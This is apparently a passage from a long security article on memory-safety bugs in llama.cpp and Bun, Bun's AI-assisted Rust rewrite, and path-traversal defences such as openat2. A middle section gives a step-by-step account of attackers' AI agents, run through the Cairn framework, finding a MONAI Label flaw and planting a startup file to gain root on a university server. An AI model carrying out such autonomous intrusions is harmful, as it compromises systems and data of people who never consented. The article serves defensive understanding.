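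The stored graph kept the buffers' addresses, but the client could free the buffers whenever it liked. VulnCheck's *llama.cpp Use-After-Free in RPC GRAPH_RECOMPUTE Handler* (2026) describes the resulting flaw, CVE-2026-39909. In outline, the objects had these lifetimes:

| Request from the client | Block of memory | Stored graph |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve a buffer and fill it | Holds the first tensor | Does not exist yet |
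| Run a graph that uses the tensor | Holds the first tensor | Contains the block's address |
| Free the buffer | Is free for reuse | Still contains the address |
| Reserve memory for other data | Holds the new data | Still contains the address |
| Run the stored graph again | Holds the new data | Treats the new data as what was there before |

According to VulnCheck, an attacker who chose the new data could read and write the server's memory at will, and use that access to run code. The attack required no login or user action.

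To prevent this, a server can keep each buffer until no stored graph refers to it, or discard a stored graph when the client frees any buffer that the graph refers to. VulnCheck lists every build before b8585 as affected.

### A rejected CVE and an insecure server

CVE-2026-39909 is no longer a valid CVE, because its status changed to rejected on 2 September 2026. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-39909* (2026), which tracks such changes, shows no reason. VulnCheck, a security company that can assign CVE numbers, had published the record on 21 August, almost five months after the flaw became public on 30 March. VulnCheck credited Olivier Laflamme with discovering the flaw and scored it 9.2 (Critical) on CVSS 4.0 and 8.1 (High) on CVSS 3.1.

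An authority may also reject a CVE number because it duplicates another or because of an administrative mistake, so a rejection doesn't prove that the bug never existed. Another possible reason is that llama.cpp's *Security Policy* tells users not to use the RPC server on an untrusted network and doesn't count problems that come from ignoring this advice as vulnerabilities. But an earlier flaw in the server does have a CVE. GitHub's *CVE-2026-34159* (2026) describes how the server skipped bounds checks on some of the tensors it received, a flaw the developers fixed in build b8492.

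The llama.cpp documentation describes the RPC server as a proof of concept that is "fragile and insecure", and warns users never to run it on an open network or in a sensitive environment. According to Root Cause, a blog that examined the server's code, the design is a bigger problem than the message handling because the server has no authentication or sandbox.

Operators should therefore install b8585 or later and keep the server on a private network. The update is easier to miss now that the CVE record has been rejected, because scanners that rely on valid CVE records may no longer warn about older builds.

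Other parts of llama.cpp have had memory errors. eSecurity Planet reports that Cyera audited the software and found use-after-free errors, integer overflows and out-of-bounds accesses, for which VulnCheck assigned ten CVE numbers. One of them, CVE-2026-43631, is a use-after-free in the ordinary inference server. VulnCheck lists builds up to b9060, the latest at the time, as affected.

### Two bugs in Bun

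Bun, which Anthropic has owned since December 2025, runs JavaScript programs outside a browser. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), lists 13 bugs that his team fixed in version 1.3.14 and calls them a small sample. Four are use-after-free errors, two are out-of-bounds accesses and one is a double free. Five are memory leaks, in which the program never releases some of its memory. Such a leak can exhaust a machine's memory but, unlike the Ollama flaw, doesn't disclose what the memory contains.

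One of the use-after-free errors was in the code for compression streams, which take in data piece by piece and produce a smaller version. Bun compresses each piece on a background thread, so the main thread can continue with the program's JavaScript. Sumner's description implies this order of events:

1. The program writes some data to the stream. A background thread starts to compress it, using a block of memory that holds the compressor's working data.
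2. The program resets the stream before the thread has finished.
3. The reset releases memory that the thread is still using.
4. The thread continues with the old address, where the allocator may by now have put something else.

If the thread finishes before the reset, nothing goes wrong, so a test could run this code many times without a crash. Bun has to refuse the reset or delay it until the write is complete.

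A second bug affected UDP sockets, which programs use to send short messages over a network. The message was stored in a buffer that JavaScript can detach. Detaching a buffer leaves it empty and passes its memory to a new owner, which may free it.

1. The program asks Bun to send the contents of a buffer.
2. Bun notes the address and length of the data.
3. Bun converts another argument of the call to a plain value, such as a number. JavaScript lets an object define its own conversion function, so the program's code runs at this point.
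4. That function detaches the buffer.
5. Bun sends the noted number of bytes from the noted address, although the buffer no longer owns that memory.

This bug resembles a check-to-use race but requires no second thread or process. Bun could avoid it by converting all the arguments before recording the address.

Sumner presents the listed bugs as crashes and other stability problems. He doesn't claim that anyone attacked Claude Code through them, and most would be hard for a stranger to trigger. Both examples require the running program to make unusual calls at the wrong moment, and the JavaScript in Claude Code comes from Anthropic. A stranger's repository could contain JavaScript that makes those calls, but if Ana's agent runs that code without a sandbox, the code already has her permissions and can do harm without a memory error.

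The double free is a partial exception. It was in Bun's parser for CSS, the language that styles web pages, and a certain combination of CSS rules triggered it. An agent might use this parser when it builds a project with Bun, but not when it only reads a CSS file as text.

### Garbage-collected and manually managed memory

The JavaScript engine has a garbage collector, which regularly finds objects the program can no longer reach and frees their memory. In Zig, the language in which Sumner's team wrote most of Bun, programmers must free memory themselves, as in C. Many of Bun's objects have a part in each language. For example, a socket appears in JavaScript as an ordinary object, but the details of the connection are in memory that Zig code has to free.

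Neither side automatically tracks what the other is still using. The collector finds objects in use by following references from known starting points. It also scans the stack, the memory that holds the current functions' variables, for anything that looks like an object's address. If Zig code keeps the only address of an object somewhere else, the collector may release the object while the code is still using it.

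The opposite mistake causes a leak. Bun counted the references to each file watcher, and an error in the count made the garbage collector treat every watcher as permanently in use. Its memory was never freed, even after the program closed it.

JavaScript code can also run in the middle of a Bun operation, as it did in the socket bug. In Bun's code for HTTP/2, a web protocol, a callback could start a new request while Bun was still processing an earlier one. The new request could make Bun's table of streams grow and move elsewhere in memory, but the interrupted code still had addresses in the old table.

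Every line of Zig that calls into JavaScript therefore needs the same careful review. Sumner doesn't blame Zig. He writes that other Zig users don't have these bugs, and that so few programs mix the two kinds of memory that no language is really designed for it.

### AddressSanitizer and fuzzing

Bun's developers already used two common methods for finding memory errors. One was AddressSanitizer (ASan), a compiler feature that adds a check before each memory access. ASan marks released blocks and the gaps around live ones as forbidden, and it delays the reuse of released blocks so that they stay forbidden for longer. When the program touches forbidden memory, ASan stops it and reports where in the code this happened. Without ASan, the program might continue with damaged data and crash much later, or not at all. The checks slow a program down, so developers mostly use them in tests. Sumner's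 team modified the Zig compiler to support ASan and ran Bun's whole test suite with it after every change.

Fuzzing runs a program on a very large number of generated inputs to find some that make it fail. Bun's team used Fuzzilli, which generates small JavaScript programs. The developers of Chrome's and Safari's JavaScript engines also use it. Fuzzing and ASan complement each other because the fuzzer tries combinations that no programmer would think to test, and ASan detects errors that would not cause a crash by themselves.

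Bun's developers found one double free with Fuzzilli. Two parts of Bun shared the memory that held a file path, and each part freed it if a later step failed. Fuzzilli generated a program that made such a step fail, and a build with ASan confirmed the error. The developers fixed it by giving each part its own copy of the path.

Both methods can only find errors in code that runs during the test. An error handler may run once in a million operations, and a race between threads may occur only after a delay of exactly the right length. Both methods also catch a mistake only after a programmer has made it. Sumner notes that fuzzing starts only once a change has been merged into Bun.

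Many errors still got through. In its plan for the rewrite, quoted in the forum thread *TWiR quote of the week*, the team reports that 108 of the last 150 changes merged into Bun concerned memory safety or a related problem, such as a failure to release memory after an error. The team estimates that a language with automatic cleanup and compile-time ownership checks would have rejected the faulty code in 75 of these cases. These numbers are best treated as rough, because the team was arguing for the rewrite and the quoted passage doesn't explain how the changes were classified.

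llama.cpp had a simpler gap in its testing. Root Cause found fuzzers for llama.cpp in OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software, but none of them tested the RPC server.

### Ownership in Rust

Rust prevents most use-after-free errors by tracking which variable is responsible for each piece of memory. The compiler rejects this five-line example:

```rust
let notes = String::from("buy milk");
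let owner = notes;
let view = &owner;
drop(owner);
println!("{view}");
```

Line 1 puts a short text on the heap and makes `notes` its owner. Line 2 moves ownership to `owner`. A value can have only one owner at a time, so the program can no longer use `notes`. On line 3, `view` borrows the text, so it can read the text but isn't responsible for releasing it. Line 4 releases the text, and line 5 tries to print it through `view`.

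In C, the equivalent program could compile and then read freed memory. Rust's compiler reports an error at line 4 because line 5 still uses the borrowed text. Without line 5, the program is valid. The compiler would also reject a second `drop(owner)`, which would be a double free. The borrow checker is the part of the compiler that enforces these rules for borrowed values.

Programmers rarely need to write line 4, because Rust releases a value automatically when its owner goes out of scope, for example at the end of a function. In Zig, the programmer adds a cleanup statement wherever one is needed. Omitting the cleanup causes a leak, and running it twice can cause a double free. Rust's automatic cleanup makes both mistakes less likely, though even correct Rust can leak memory.

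Rust also lets a function change a value only while nothing else is borrowing it. If a background thread borrows a compressor, the compiler rejects code that would reset the compressor before the borrow ends. This check works only if the compiler can analyze both uses, which it can't do when one of them is in a C library or behind a raw address.

### 535,496 lines in 11 days

Sumner had expected a rewrite to take a small team a year, during which the team couldn't add features or fix bugs. Instead, he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig. The work took 11 days, ending on 14 May 2026, and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

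He first spent about three hours working out with the model how each Zig pattern should look in Rust. The model then examined every field of every data structure to determine how long its memory had to last. He asked for a literal translation that kept Bun's structure, and planned to make the code more like ordinary Rust later. At the peak, about 64 copies of the model ran at once. For each change, one copy wrote the code and at least two others looked for faults in it, without seeing the first copy's reasoning.

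The first full translation produced about 16,000 compiler errors. The models fixed these, then worked on the failing tests until the whole suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. Bun's developers had written the suite in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so it could test the new version unchanged.

By July 2026, Bun had offered the Rust version only as a preview, numbered 1.4.0, but Claude Code had been using it since 17 June. Willison (2026) checked his own copy of Claude Code and found that version number and the names of 563 Rust source files.

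Sumner and his team work for Anthropic, as he discloses at the top of his post. Anthropic benefits if readers believe its model can do such work, so independent checks of the result matter more than usual.

### Where the compiler could not help

In Rust code marked `unsafe`, programmers can use raw addresses and call C functions, and the compiler does not check that they do so correctly. Go's `unsafe` package had a similar role in the Ollama flaw.

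Sumner's own post contains a use-after-free at such a boundary. Bun uses libuv, a C library, to communicate with other programs on Windows. In one place, the translated code closed a pipe, a channel for passing data between programs:

1. Rust code owned the memory for the pipe and asked libuv to close it.
2. libuv noted the pipe's address and returned at once. It would finish the work a moment later.
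3. The variable that owned the pipe went out of scope, so Rust released the memory automatically.
4. libuv would then use the released memory and call a function that released it again.

The code compiled because nothing in it indicated to the compiler that libuv still had the address. Rust's automatic cleanup helped cause the bug. One of the reviewing models found it before the code was merged into Bun. The fix prevents Rust from freeing the memory automatically, so only the function that libuv calls at the end frees it.

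The reviewers missed another error. Within days of the merge, a bug report showed that the code failed basic checks with Miri, a tool that runs Rust programs to detect undefined behaviour. Undefined behaviour includes operations, such as a use-after-free, after which the language does not guarantee what the program will do. According to its documentation, Miri also detects out-of-bounds accesses, invalid uses of uninitialised data and data races.

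Random Chaos' *Bun's Rust rewrite ships undefined behavior, fails basic Miri checks* describes the example in the report. A short program stored some bytes, created one of Bun's path objects from them, and freed the bytes. It could still get a reference to the freed memory from the path object. The program contained no unsafe code. Bun's function did, but its developers had marked it as safe to call, so the compiler did not reject the program.

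This is more serious than an ordinary bug in an `unsafe` block, because programmers who rely on that label and review only the marked blocks will miss use-after-frees that start in safe code. The report doesn't show that Bun used the function in this order, or that an attacker could make it do so. According to *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), a summary of the report, the proposed fix marks the function as unsafe. That makes callers responsible for keeping the bytes in memory, but the compiler still can't check whether they do.

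A similar error turned up in Bun later that month, when the new code read a buffer after releasing it. Bun (2026) describes a change that fixed this by transferring ownership of the bytes to the part of the program that needs them later. In other places, the same change used a function that hides a value's lifetime from the compiler, with comments explaining why this should be safe.

Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which an AI system generated on 21 May, counted 13,365 unsafe blocks in the new code. The compiler can't fully check these blocks. The audit estimated that the developers could replace about 9,300 of them with safe code and would have to keep about 4,000. Its first recommendation was to fix functions wrongly labelled as safe, which wouldn't reduce the number of unsafe blocks.

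In July, Sumner counted about 13,000 uses of the `unsafe` keyword, covering about 27,000 of 780,000 lines, or roughly 3.5%, although he gives 4%. Most blocks were single lines, such as a call to a C library. The percentage helps estimate how much code needs special review, but not how many memory errors remain, because one wrong assumption in an unsafe block can affect safe code anywhere.

The port also left Bun's code in other languages in place. About a fifth of Bun's own code was C++ before the port, and Bun still includes the JavaScript engine JavaScriptCore, the database SQLite and several other C and C++ libraries. According to the rewrite plan, about 14 of the 108 memory-related changes were in C++ code, mostly for problems that would remain in any language.

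Miri now tests a growing part of the new code. It only checks the operations that a test runs, so a clean result doesn't prove that the rest of the code is sound, and it can't follow most calls into C libraries. The developers have also added continuous fuzzing of Bun's parsers, which had led to about 15 fixes by July, and they still use ASan's companion tool to find leaks.

### Was Zig the problem?

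Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, attributes Bun's bugs more to its developers' priorities than to the language. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) argues that projects get rid of bugs mainly by spending time finding them, and that Bun's team spent that time on new features. He contrasts Bun with TigerBeetle, a database also written in Zig, whose developers did take the time to find bugs.

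Sumner agrees that other projects use Zig without such trouble, but TigerBeetle is an imperfect comparison because it doesn't contain a garbage-collected JavaScript engine. Kelley shows that careful teams can write reliable Zig. This is compatible with Sumner's claim that his team would make fewer mistakes if a compiler checked more of their code.

Kelley's argument about the tests is stronger. He asks why anyone should trust the test suite to catch the bugs in a million new lines if it had missed so many in the Zig version. The tests are good evidence that the port behaves as before in the situations they cover, but much weaker evidence about rare errors and timing, where most of Bun's memory bugs were. The compiler's checks partly make up for this in safe Rust, but in the unsafe blocks Bun depends on reviews, most of them by the same model that wrote the code. Kelley overlooks those reviews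 when he calls the code unreviewed, though Sumner says only that he read "a lot" of it himself.

AkitaOnRails likes Zig but, in *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026), defends the port as well executed, citing the preparation and the trial run on three files as evidence that Sumner didn't simply ask a model for a rewrite and hope it worked.

Kelley also disputes that Bun was fuzzing its Zig code diligently. He writes that Bun's team told him on calls that they weren't fuzzing anything. Fuzzilli found the double free, so someone did fuzz the Zig version, but the finding doesn't show when the fuzzing began or whether it was continuous.

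Some of the improvement didn't require Rust. Zig can produce release builds that check array bounds, but Bun's developers used them only on Windows and chose faster, unchecked builds for macOS and Linux. Rust keeps bounds checks in release builds. After the port, these checks caught a mistake that the models had copied from the Zig code, in which Bun tried to write one position past the end of a list. The new version stopped with an error instead of overwriting memory, and Sumner acknowledges that a checked Zig build would have done the same. Bounds checks would not have solved Bun's use-after-free problem, which Rust does more to prevent.

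Sumner reports that version 1.4.0 fixes 128 bugs from 1.3.14, and that the port introduced 19 known new ones, all of which have since been fixed. The 128 range from crashes to help text in the wrong colour, and he doesn't say how many were memory errors. The clearest measurement is of a memory leak. After 2,000 builds of a test project in one process, the Zig version used 6,745 MB of memory and the Rust version used 609 MB. An earlier attempt to fix this leak in Zig failed because the developers weren't confident that the cleanup code was correct.

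### Google's experience with Android

Google has used Rust in Android for much longer. In November 2025, it reported that memory errors made up less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities, down from 76% in 2019. It estimated about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines of Android's C and C++ code, compared with 0.2 per million lines of Rust.

The estimate for Rust is based on one vulnerability in about 5 million lines of code, which Google found before releasing the code. One or two more discoveries would change the estimate considerably, and researchers have had less time to search the newer Rust code. Even so, the estimate would have to be too low by a factor of hundreds for Rust's advantage to be small.

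Bun may not do as well as Android. Google focused on writing new components in Rust, so developers could plan ownership from the start. Bun's developers translated an existing program as literally as possible, so the new code kept many of the old code's raw pointers and shared objects. The audit's list of removable unsafe blocks is a better guide to Bun's progress than Android's average.

Google's approach is also more practical for a project like llama.cpp, whose developers could write new file parsers and network code in a memory-safe language without translating the existing C and C++. They would still need to test and isolate that older code, and harden it through the compiler and allocator.

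## A path traversal used in an attack: MONAI Label

Most of the evidence about the flaws above comes from tests by researchers and developers, but in September 2026 attackers used a path traversal in MONAI Label to take control of a university's server. MONAI Label is an open-source server that research teams use to label medical scans and train AI models on them. Like many tool servers, it accepts files from clients over a network and saves them to disk, though it isn't an agent itself. The attackers were running their own agents, which according to Amazon found the flaw.

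### The flaw and its fix

A client that uploads a scan or label to MONAI Label also sends an identifier for the file. MONAI Label added this identifier to the path of its storage folder and wrote the file there without checking that the resulting path was still inside the folder, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026). The flaw, CVE-2026-133968, affects versions 0.8.5 and earlier and has a score of 9.8 (Critical).

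Unstructured's library had a similar flaw in how it handled the names of email attachments, but an attacker had to get a message into an application that processed its attachments. MONAI Label took the identifier directly from whoever connected, and by default it required no login. An attacker who could reach the server over the network didn't need a malicious document, a prompt injection or any action by a user.

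The repaired code works out where each upload would go and rejects any that would land outside the approved folders. It also rejects empty names and names that begin with a dot, which include ".." and the names of the hidden files where many Linux programs keep their settings.

The developers released this fix in version 0.8.6 on 22 November 2026, according to Mynavi News' *AIエージェントが約11分で未知の脆弱性を発見・悪用、AWSが攻撃の実態を報告* (2026). The Hacker News had correctly reported a day earlier that no fixed version was available. If strangers could reach a server while it ran an older version, the developers also advise checking it for suspicious file changes before putting it back into service. The update doesn't remove anything an attacker has already planted.

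### From a file write to control of the server

The attackers used Cairn, an open-source framework that runs agents as automated penetration testers, which look for ways to break into a system. According to Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026), the human operator supplied a list of addresses at East Asian universities outside mainland China and a goal, "obtain shell access", meaning the ability to enter commands on a server. The agents chose the methods. Against MONAI Label, they proceeded as follows:

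1. The agents identified the software on a university's server and mapped its API, the set of requests that it accepts.
2. They found that the upload function did not check file names, and they used it to write files outside the storage folder.
3. In a later session, they used the same flaw to plant a file that Python runs automatically whenever it starts.
4. They triggered MONAI Label's training feature, which started a new Python process. This process ran the planted file and gave the attackers a connection with the permissions of root, the Linux administrator account.

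This server was evidently running MONAI Label as root. As with Unstructured's library, the attackers would have gained much less under an ordinary account.

The operator later gave the agents a tunnel, a relayed network connection, into a second university that used the same software. Amazon believes the attackers had broken in there through the same flaw but has not confirmed it. According to Infobae's *Amazon identifica falla en un software médico, tomaron servidor en 11 minutos* (2026), Amazon reported no theft of scans or patient data.

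### What took 11 minutes

Amazon's figure of about 11 minutes covers the time from mapping the API to the first successful file write. It excludes the later session in which the agents gained root access. Some headlines combined the two, including IBTimes UK's *Root Access in 11 Minutes*.

The figure also leaves out the agents' failures, which took up much of the roughly 48-hour campaign. At one university, they spent about 16 hours and 148 actions on a Redis database without gaining control of it. In another operation, they tried more than 30,000 username and password combinations over six hours, and none worked.

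Cairn was also slower and less reliable elsewhere. Help Net Security describes research by the security company NorForge on attackers who ran more than 1,100 Cairn projects. About one task in ten reached its goal, and the successful ones took just under 23 hours on average. That average covers whole tasks, so it isn't directly comparable with the 11 minutes for one stage, but it gives a better idea of how long such an attack takes.

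A fast result is plausible for this type of bug. To test for a path traversal, an agent can send a file name and see where the file ends up, often within seconds. Exploiting a heap overflow like the one in vLLM's video decoder also requires knowledge of how the program arranges its memory. The agents tried to corrupt memory in the Redis database and failed. Their success with MONAI Label is therefore weak evidence that they could exploit memory errors at a similar speed.

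### How firm Amazon's account is

Amazon found the operator's Cairn control panel on 10 September. The panel was on the internet without a password, so Amazon could read the agents' settings, the operator's prompts and the history of each run. Such direct evidence is unusual; investigators normally have to infer an attacker's methods from what remains on the victim's machines, which rarely shows whether a person or a program chose each step.

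Amazon concludes with high confidence that the flaw was a zero-day, meaning that attackers used it before the software's developers could offer a fix. IANS's *AI agents linked to China exploited Medical Software Zero-Day* explains that Amazon found no earlier fix, bug report, advisory or database entry for it. The flaw was therefore not publicly documented, but somebody else could still have known about it privately. The run history is better evidence that the agents found it themselves.

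MONAI Label's developers have confirmed the flaw, so the attackers' logs aren't the only evidence that it exists. The evidence for the 11 minutes, the root access and the agents' independence is Amazon's reading of those logs. Amazon has not named the universities, so outsiders can't easily check its account. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 23 November. Its notice, reproduced in NewsBreak's *CISA adds two known exploited vulnerabilities to catalog*, cites "evidence of active exploitation" without describing it. The listing can't count as independent confirmation because CISA may have relied on Amazon's report, published three days earlier.

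Amazon attributes the campaign to a China-linked actor with only moderate confidence, and it names no group or government. Its reasons are prompts in Simplified Chinese, settings for China's time zone, and targets that could plausibly interest China. The first two are weak evidence of motive, since the largest group of Cairn users that NorForge found also spoke Chinese and was after money. The choice of universities is more consistent with espionage, but that evidence is circumstantial.

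Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep finds the lack of a skilled human more remarkable than the attack's speed, according to Playtech's *Hackerii folosesc inteligența artificială pentru a prelua controlul serverelor*. He has a good point, since a skilled tester might also have found an unchecked file name quickly, but the agents' operator apparently needed only a list of addresses and a goal. A person still chose the targets and supplied the tunnel to the second network.

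### AI systems that find bugs for defenders

Defenders use AI to search for the same kinds of bugs. In May 2026, Microsoft announced that its agentic security system had found 16 new vulnerabilities in Windows networking code, according to a post reproduced by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. The same post describes a heap buffer overflow in the web server NGINX that researchers at depthfirst found that month with an AI-assisted platform. The bug had been in the code since 2008. According to the post, it affected about a third of all websites, but this figure probably includes every site that uses NGINX, even those whose settings didn't expose the bug.

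Microsoft's count of 16 vulnerabilities doesn't show how many false reports the system produced or how long engineers spent checking them. Checking can take considerable work. In the survey of tool servers by Huang and colleagues, a language model flagged code, but the researchers still had to test the candidates and report flaws to maintainers.

Some path bugs suit this kind of search because the correct code already exists nearby. The broader MONAI framework, a separate program from MONAI Label, had one in versions up to 1.5.1. NVD's *CVE-2026-21851 Detail* describes a download function that unpacked archives without checking the file paths inside them, which allowed a Zip Slip attack. Similar functions in the same code used a safe routine. A system that compares related functions could detect the difference, even without understanding the program's purpose.

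Attackers can make the same comparison when the source code is public. Google's threat researchers reported an earlier case than MONAI Label of attackers using AI in this way. In May 2026, they described a zero-day exploit that criminals had probably built with AI and planned to use against many victims at once, according to Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026).

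### The time available for patching

Attackers can compare patched code with the old version, work out what flaw the patch fixes, and attack systems whose operators haven't installed it. On 10 September 2026, GitLab, a platform for storing and building software, fixed a path traversal that let strangers read files from its servers. The security company watchTowr had detected probes for the flaw by 06:00 UTC the next day, according to SC Media's *Max severity GitLab path traversal flaw under active reconnaissance*. CISA gave US civilian agencies until 15 September to install the fix, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Hackers Exploit Maximum Severity Flaw in GitLabs* reports.

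Nobody has shown that AI sped up the GitLab probes, but Infosecurity Magazine reports warnings from security experts that AI tools help attackers exploit newly disclosed flaws much sooner. The effect depends on how quickly operators install updates. The table uses invented times, counted from the release of a patch:

| Attackers have a working exploit after | Operator installs the patch after | Time exposed |
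|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 30 days | 23 days |
| 1 day | 30 days | 29 days |
| 1 day | 4 days | 3 days |

Faster attackers add six days of exposure for an operator who updates once a month. An operator who updates within four days would have been safe from the slower attackers but is now exposed for three days. Quick patching is still far safer than monthly patching, but it no longer guarantees that the operator patches before attacks begin.

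No operator can patch in time if the attack comes before the patch. CJ Moses, Amazon's security chief, reports an attempt to exploit a flaw called PHP2Shell on 17 October 2026, four days before its public disclosure. In the MONAI Label case, the gap was much longer:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 September | The campaign against the universities begins |
| 10 September | Amazon finds the attackers' control panel |
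| 19 October | The developers add the fix to the public source code |
| 18 November | The developers publish an advisory |
| 20 November | Amazon publishes its report |
| 22 November | The developers release version 0.8.6 |

The fixed release came 75 days after the campaign began. Anyone who followed the source code could see the fix for the last 34 of those days, but administrators who relied on packaged releases were still running the vulnerable version. Publishing the advisory four days before the release was reasonable because attackers were already using the flaw and administrators could at least turn on the login or block outside access, though the developers could have given the same advice in October.

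Faster discovery helps defenders most when they search code before they release it, because attackers can't exploit a bug that never reaches users. It also helps with old bugs like the one in NGINX, which attackers could have found at any time in 18 years. Once software is in use, attackers need only one flaw that works, while defenders have to confirm each report, write a fix that doesn't break anything else, release it and wait for others to install it. If AI speeds up only the search, reports may arrive faster than developers can deal with them.

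This is a bigger problem for small projects than for a company like Microsoft, which has paid security staff and an automatic update service. Before the fix, MONAI Label's latest release was from 2024. Large companies can also act too late. Cisco's own security scans found a path traversal in its email gateway that a malicious attachment could trigger, but by October 2026 attackers were exploiting it. CISA gave agencies three days to fix it, according to Help Net Security's *CISA flags exploited flaws in Palo Alto, Cisco and Ahsay products* (2026).

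Security companies that have studied Cairn disagree about how much patching still helps. Researchers at Gambit Security, who traced a campaign that compromised at least 27 companies, argue that fast patching is no longer enough and that organisations should prove they can restore essential systems during an attack. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, still recommends regular patching. It studied 25 Cairn operations, 10 of which succeeded, and found that the attackers mostly used weak passwords, login bypasses, and old vulnerabilities with CVE numbers. These findings suggest that regular updates would stop many of these attacks, but not attacks that use a new flaw, such as the one on MONAI Label.

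## Defences compared across the cases

In most of the file cases, a program decided that a path was safe and then, in a separate step, asked the operating system to open it. The kernel, the core of the operating system, can check and open the path in one operation, which leaves no gap for a mistake or an attacker. This does not prevent memory errors or stop an attacker whose code is already running. The main defences against those are sandboxes and hardening of native code, which is compiled code, such as C and C++, that runs directly on the processor.

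### Letting the kernel enforce the directory

Linux offers this through a system call, or request to the kernel, named `openat2`. A tool server for Ana's project could use it as follows:

1. When the server starts, it opens `/home/ana/project` and keeps the handle.
2. For each request, it gives the kernel the handle, a path relative to that directory, and a flag called `RESOLVE_BENEATH`.
3. The kernel follows the path one name at a time, including any links. If a step would leave the directory, it returns an error.
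4. Otherwise, the kernel returns a handle to the file it reached, and the server reads through that handle without looking up the name again.

According to the Linux man page *openat2(2)*, the kernel also returns an error if a change during the lookup prevents it from confirming that a ".." stayed inside the directory. The program can then try again.

The table compares this with the two older methods. The first checks whether the path starts with the string `/home/ana/project`, and the second compares whole directory names in the canonical path before opening the file.

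| Request | String prefix | Canonical path, then open | Kernel-enforced resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| `README.md`, an ordinary file | Opens it | Opens it | Opens it |
| `plan.txt` in the neighbouring `project-old` | Opens it (wrong) | Refuses | Refuses |
| `latest`, a link to the private notes | Opens the notes (wrong) | Refuses | Refuses |
| `docs/guide.md`, replaced after the check by a link to the notes | Opens the notes (wrong) | Opens the notes (wrong) | Refuses |

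In the last row, the kernel refuses the server's attempt to open the file because it finds the link. If the swap comes after the server has opened the file, the server still holds a handle to the original guide.

`RESOLVE_BENEATH` rejects absolute paths, so a server that receives one has to remove the allowed directory's path from the front before opening the file. A carelessly written server might remove `/home/ana/project` from `/home/ana/project-old/plan.txt`, leaving `-old/plan.txt`. The kernel would look for that file inside `project` and not find it, so the prefix mistake would do no harm.

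The flag also rejects absolute links that lead back into the project, so it can break legitimate links. An alternative, `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT`, treats the project as the top of the file system. The link `latest` would then lead to `private-notes.txt` inside `project`, and no such file exists there.

Linux has had `openat2` since version 5.6, and FreeBSD 13 has an equivalent. The standard C library on most Linux systems has no function for it, so developers are more likely to get this protection through a library. *Traversal-resistant file APIs* (Neil, 2025) introduced one for Go, called `os.Root`. Its first version used older system calls to resolve each path safely, and Neil planned to adopt `openat2` later for speed. In Rust, the `Dir` type in *cap-std 4.0.3* (Docs.rs) refuses a ".." or a link that leads outside its directory.

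These libraries protect a trusted program from malicious file paths, but they don't confine malicious code. According to an earlier description of cap-std on Docs.rs, the library is not a sandbox for untrusted Rust code, which could call the ordinary file functions instead.

Neil points out that Node's file functions lack the system calls that `os.Root` needs, so `os.Root` remains open to check-to-use races there. A tool server written in JavaScript has the same problem unless it uses an add-on written in another language. Node was one of the two main runtimes in the survey by Huang and colleagues, so this affects a large share of tool servers. The function in the official MCP toolkit for Python corresponds to the middle method in the table.

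`os.Root` has also had flaws. Go's *Vulnerability Report* (2026) describes CVE-2026-39822, which made `os.Root` follow a link out of the directory if the requested path ended in a slash. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-39822* explains that the system call's option for refusing links doesn't work on such a path. Two other flaws were race conditions. OSV's *GO-2026-4864* (2026) describes one that could change the permissions of a file outside the directory, and Go's *os* describes another that could disclose such a file's size and modification time but not its contents.

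A fix to a shared library reaches many programs at once, which is better than having every developer write their own containment check. But Go compiles its standard library into each program, so developers have to rebuild their tool servers with a patched version before users benefit.

### What path resolution misses

A hard link is a second name for the same file. Unlike a symbolic link, it has no target path for the kernel to resolve. If Ana's private notes also had the name `project/notes.txt`, all three methods would open them. Git doesn't store hard links, so an attacker would have to create one another way, such as through an archive or a program already running on Ana's machine.

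GCVE's *UNIX Hard Link* lists a flaw of this kind in ZeptoClaw, the agent with the strict rules on mounts. Before version 0.7.6, a hard link, a symbolic link or a race condition could get past its path checks. OpenClaw's workspace checks have rejected hard-linked files since version 2026.2.25, according to *fix(security): block workspace hardlink alias escapes*. A program can find out from the kernel how many names a file has, but it can't easily find where the other names are. Some package managers use hard links to save disk space, so rejecting every hard-linked file can interfere with ordinary projects.

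Checking that a path stays beneath `project` doesn't protect a private directory mounted inside it, because the mounted files also count as beneath `project`. Linux has a separate flag, `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV`, that refuses to cross into a mount. `os.Root` doesn't have this restriction because Neil's threat model covers only what ordinary users can create, and creating a mount normally requires administrator rights. According to comments in Go's source code, `os.Root` also doesn't block device files or the special files in `/proc`, through which Linux exposes information about running programs.

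### Sandboxes that share the host's kernel

Safe path resolution protects only the file operations that use it, while a sandbox applies to everything a process does, including anything an attacker makes it do.

The lightest sandboxes are features of the operating system. Landlock on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS can limit which files a process may open. Seccomp, also on Linux, limits which system calls a process may make. It can forbid opening files altogether but can't filter by path, so sandboxes often combine it with something like Landlock.

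OpenClaw can use NVIDIA's OpenShell sandbox, which relies on Landlock, as a backend. NVIDIA says that the sandbox's file rules can't change while it is running and that a link to an outside path gives no access. The races in OpenClaw's OpenShell backend don't contradict this, because OpenClaw's own code approved the paths involved.

Claude Code can run terminal commands in a sandbox if the user turns this on. It uses Seatbelt on macOS and, on Linux, bubblewrap, a tool that gives a process a restricted view of the disk. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, sandboxed commands can write only to the working directory by default, but they can still read most files on the computer, including the user's SSH keys, unless the user blocks that. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs the commands without it, though an administrator can change this.

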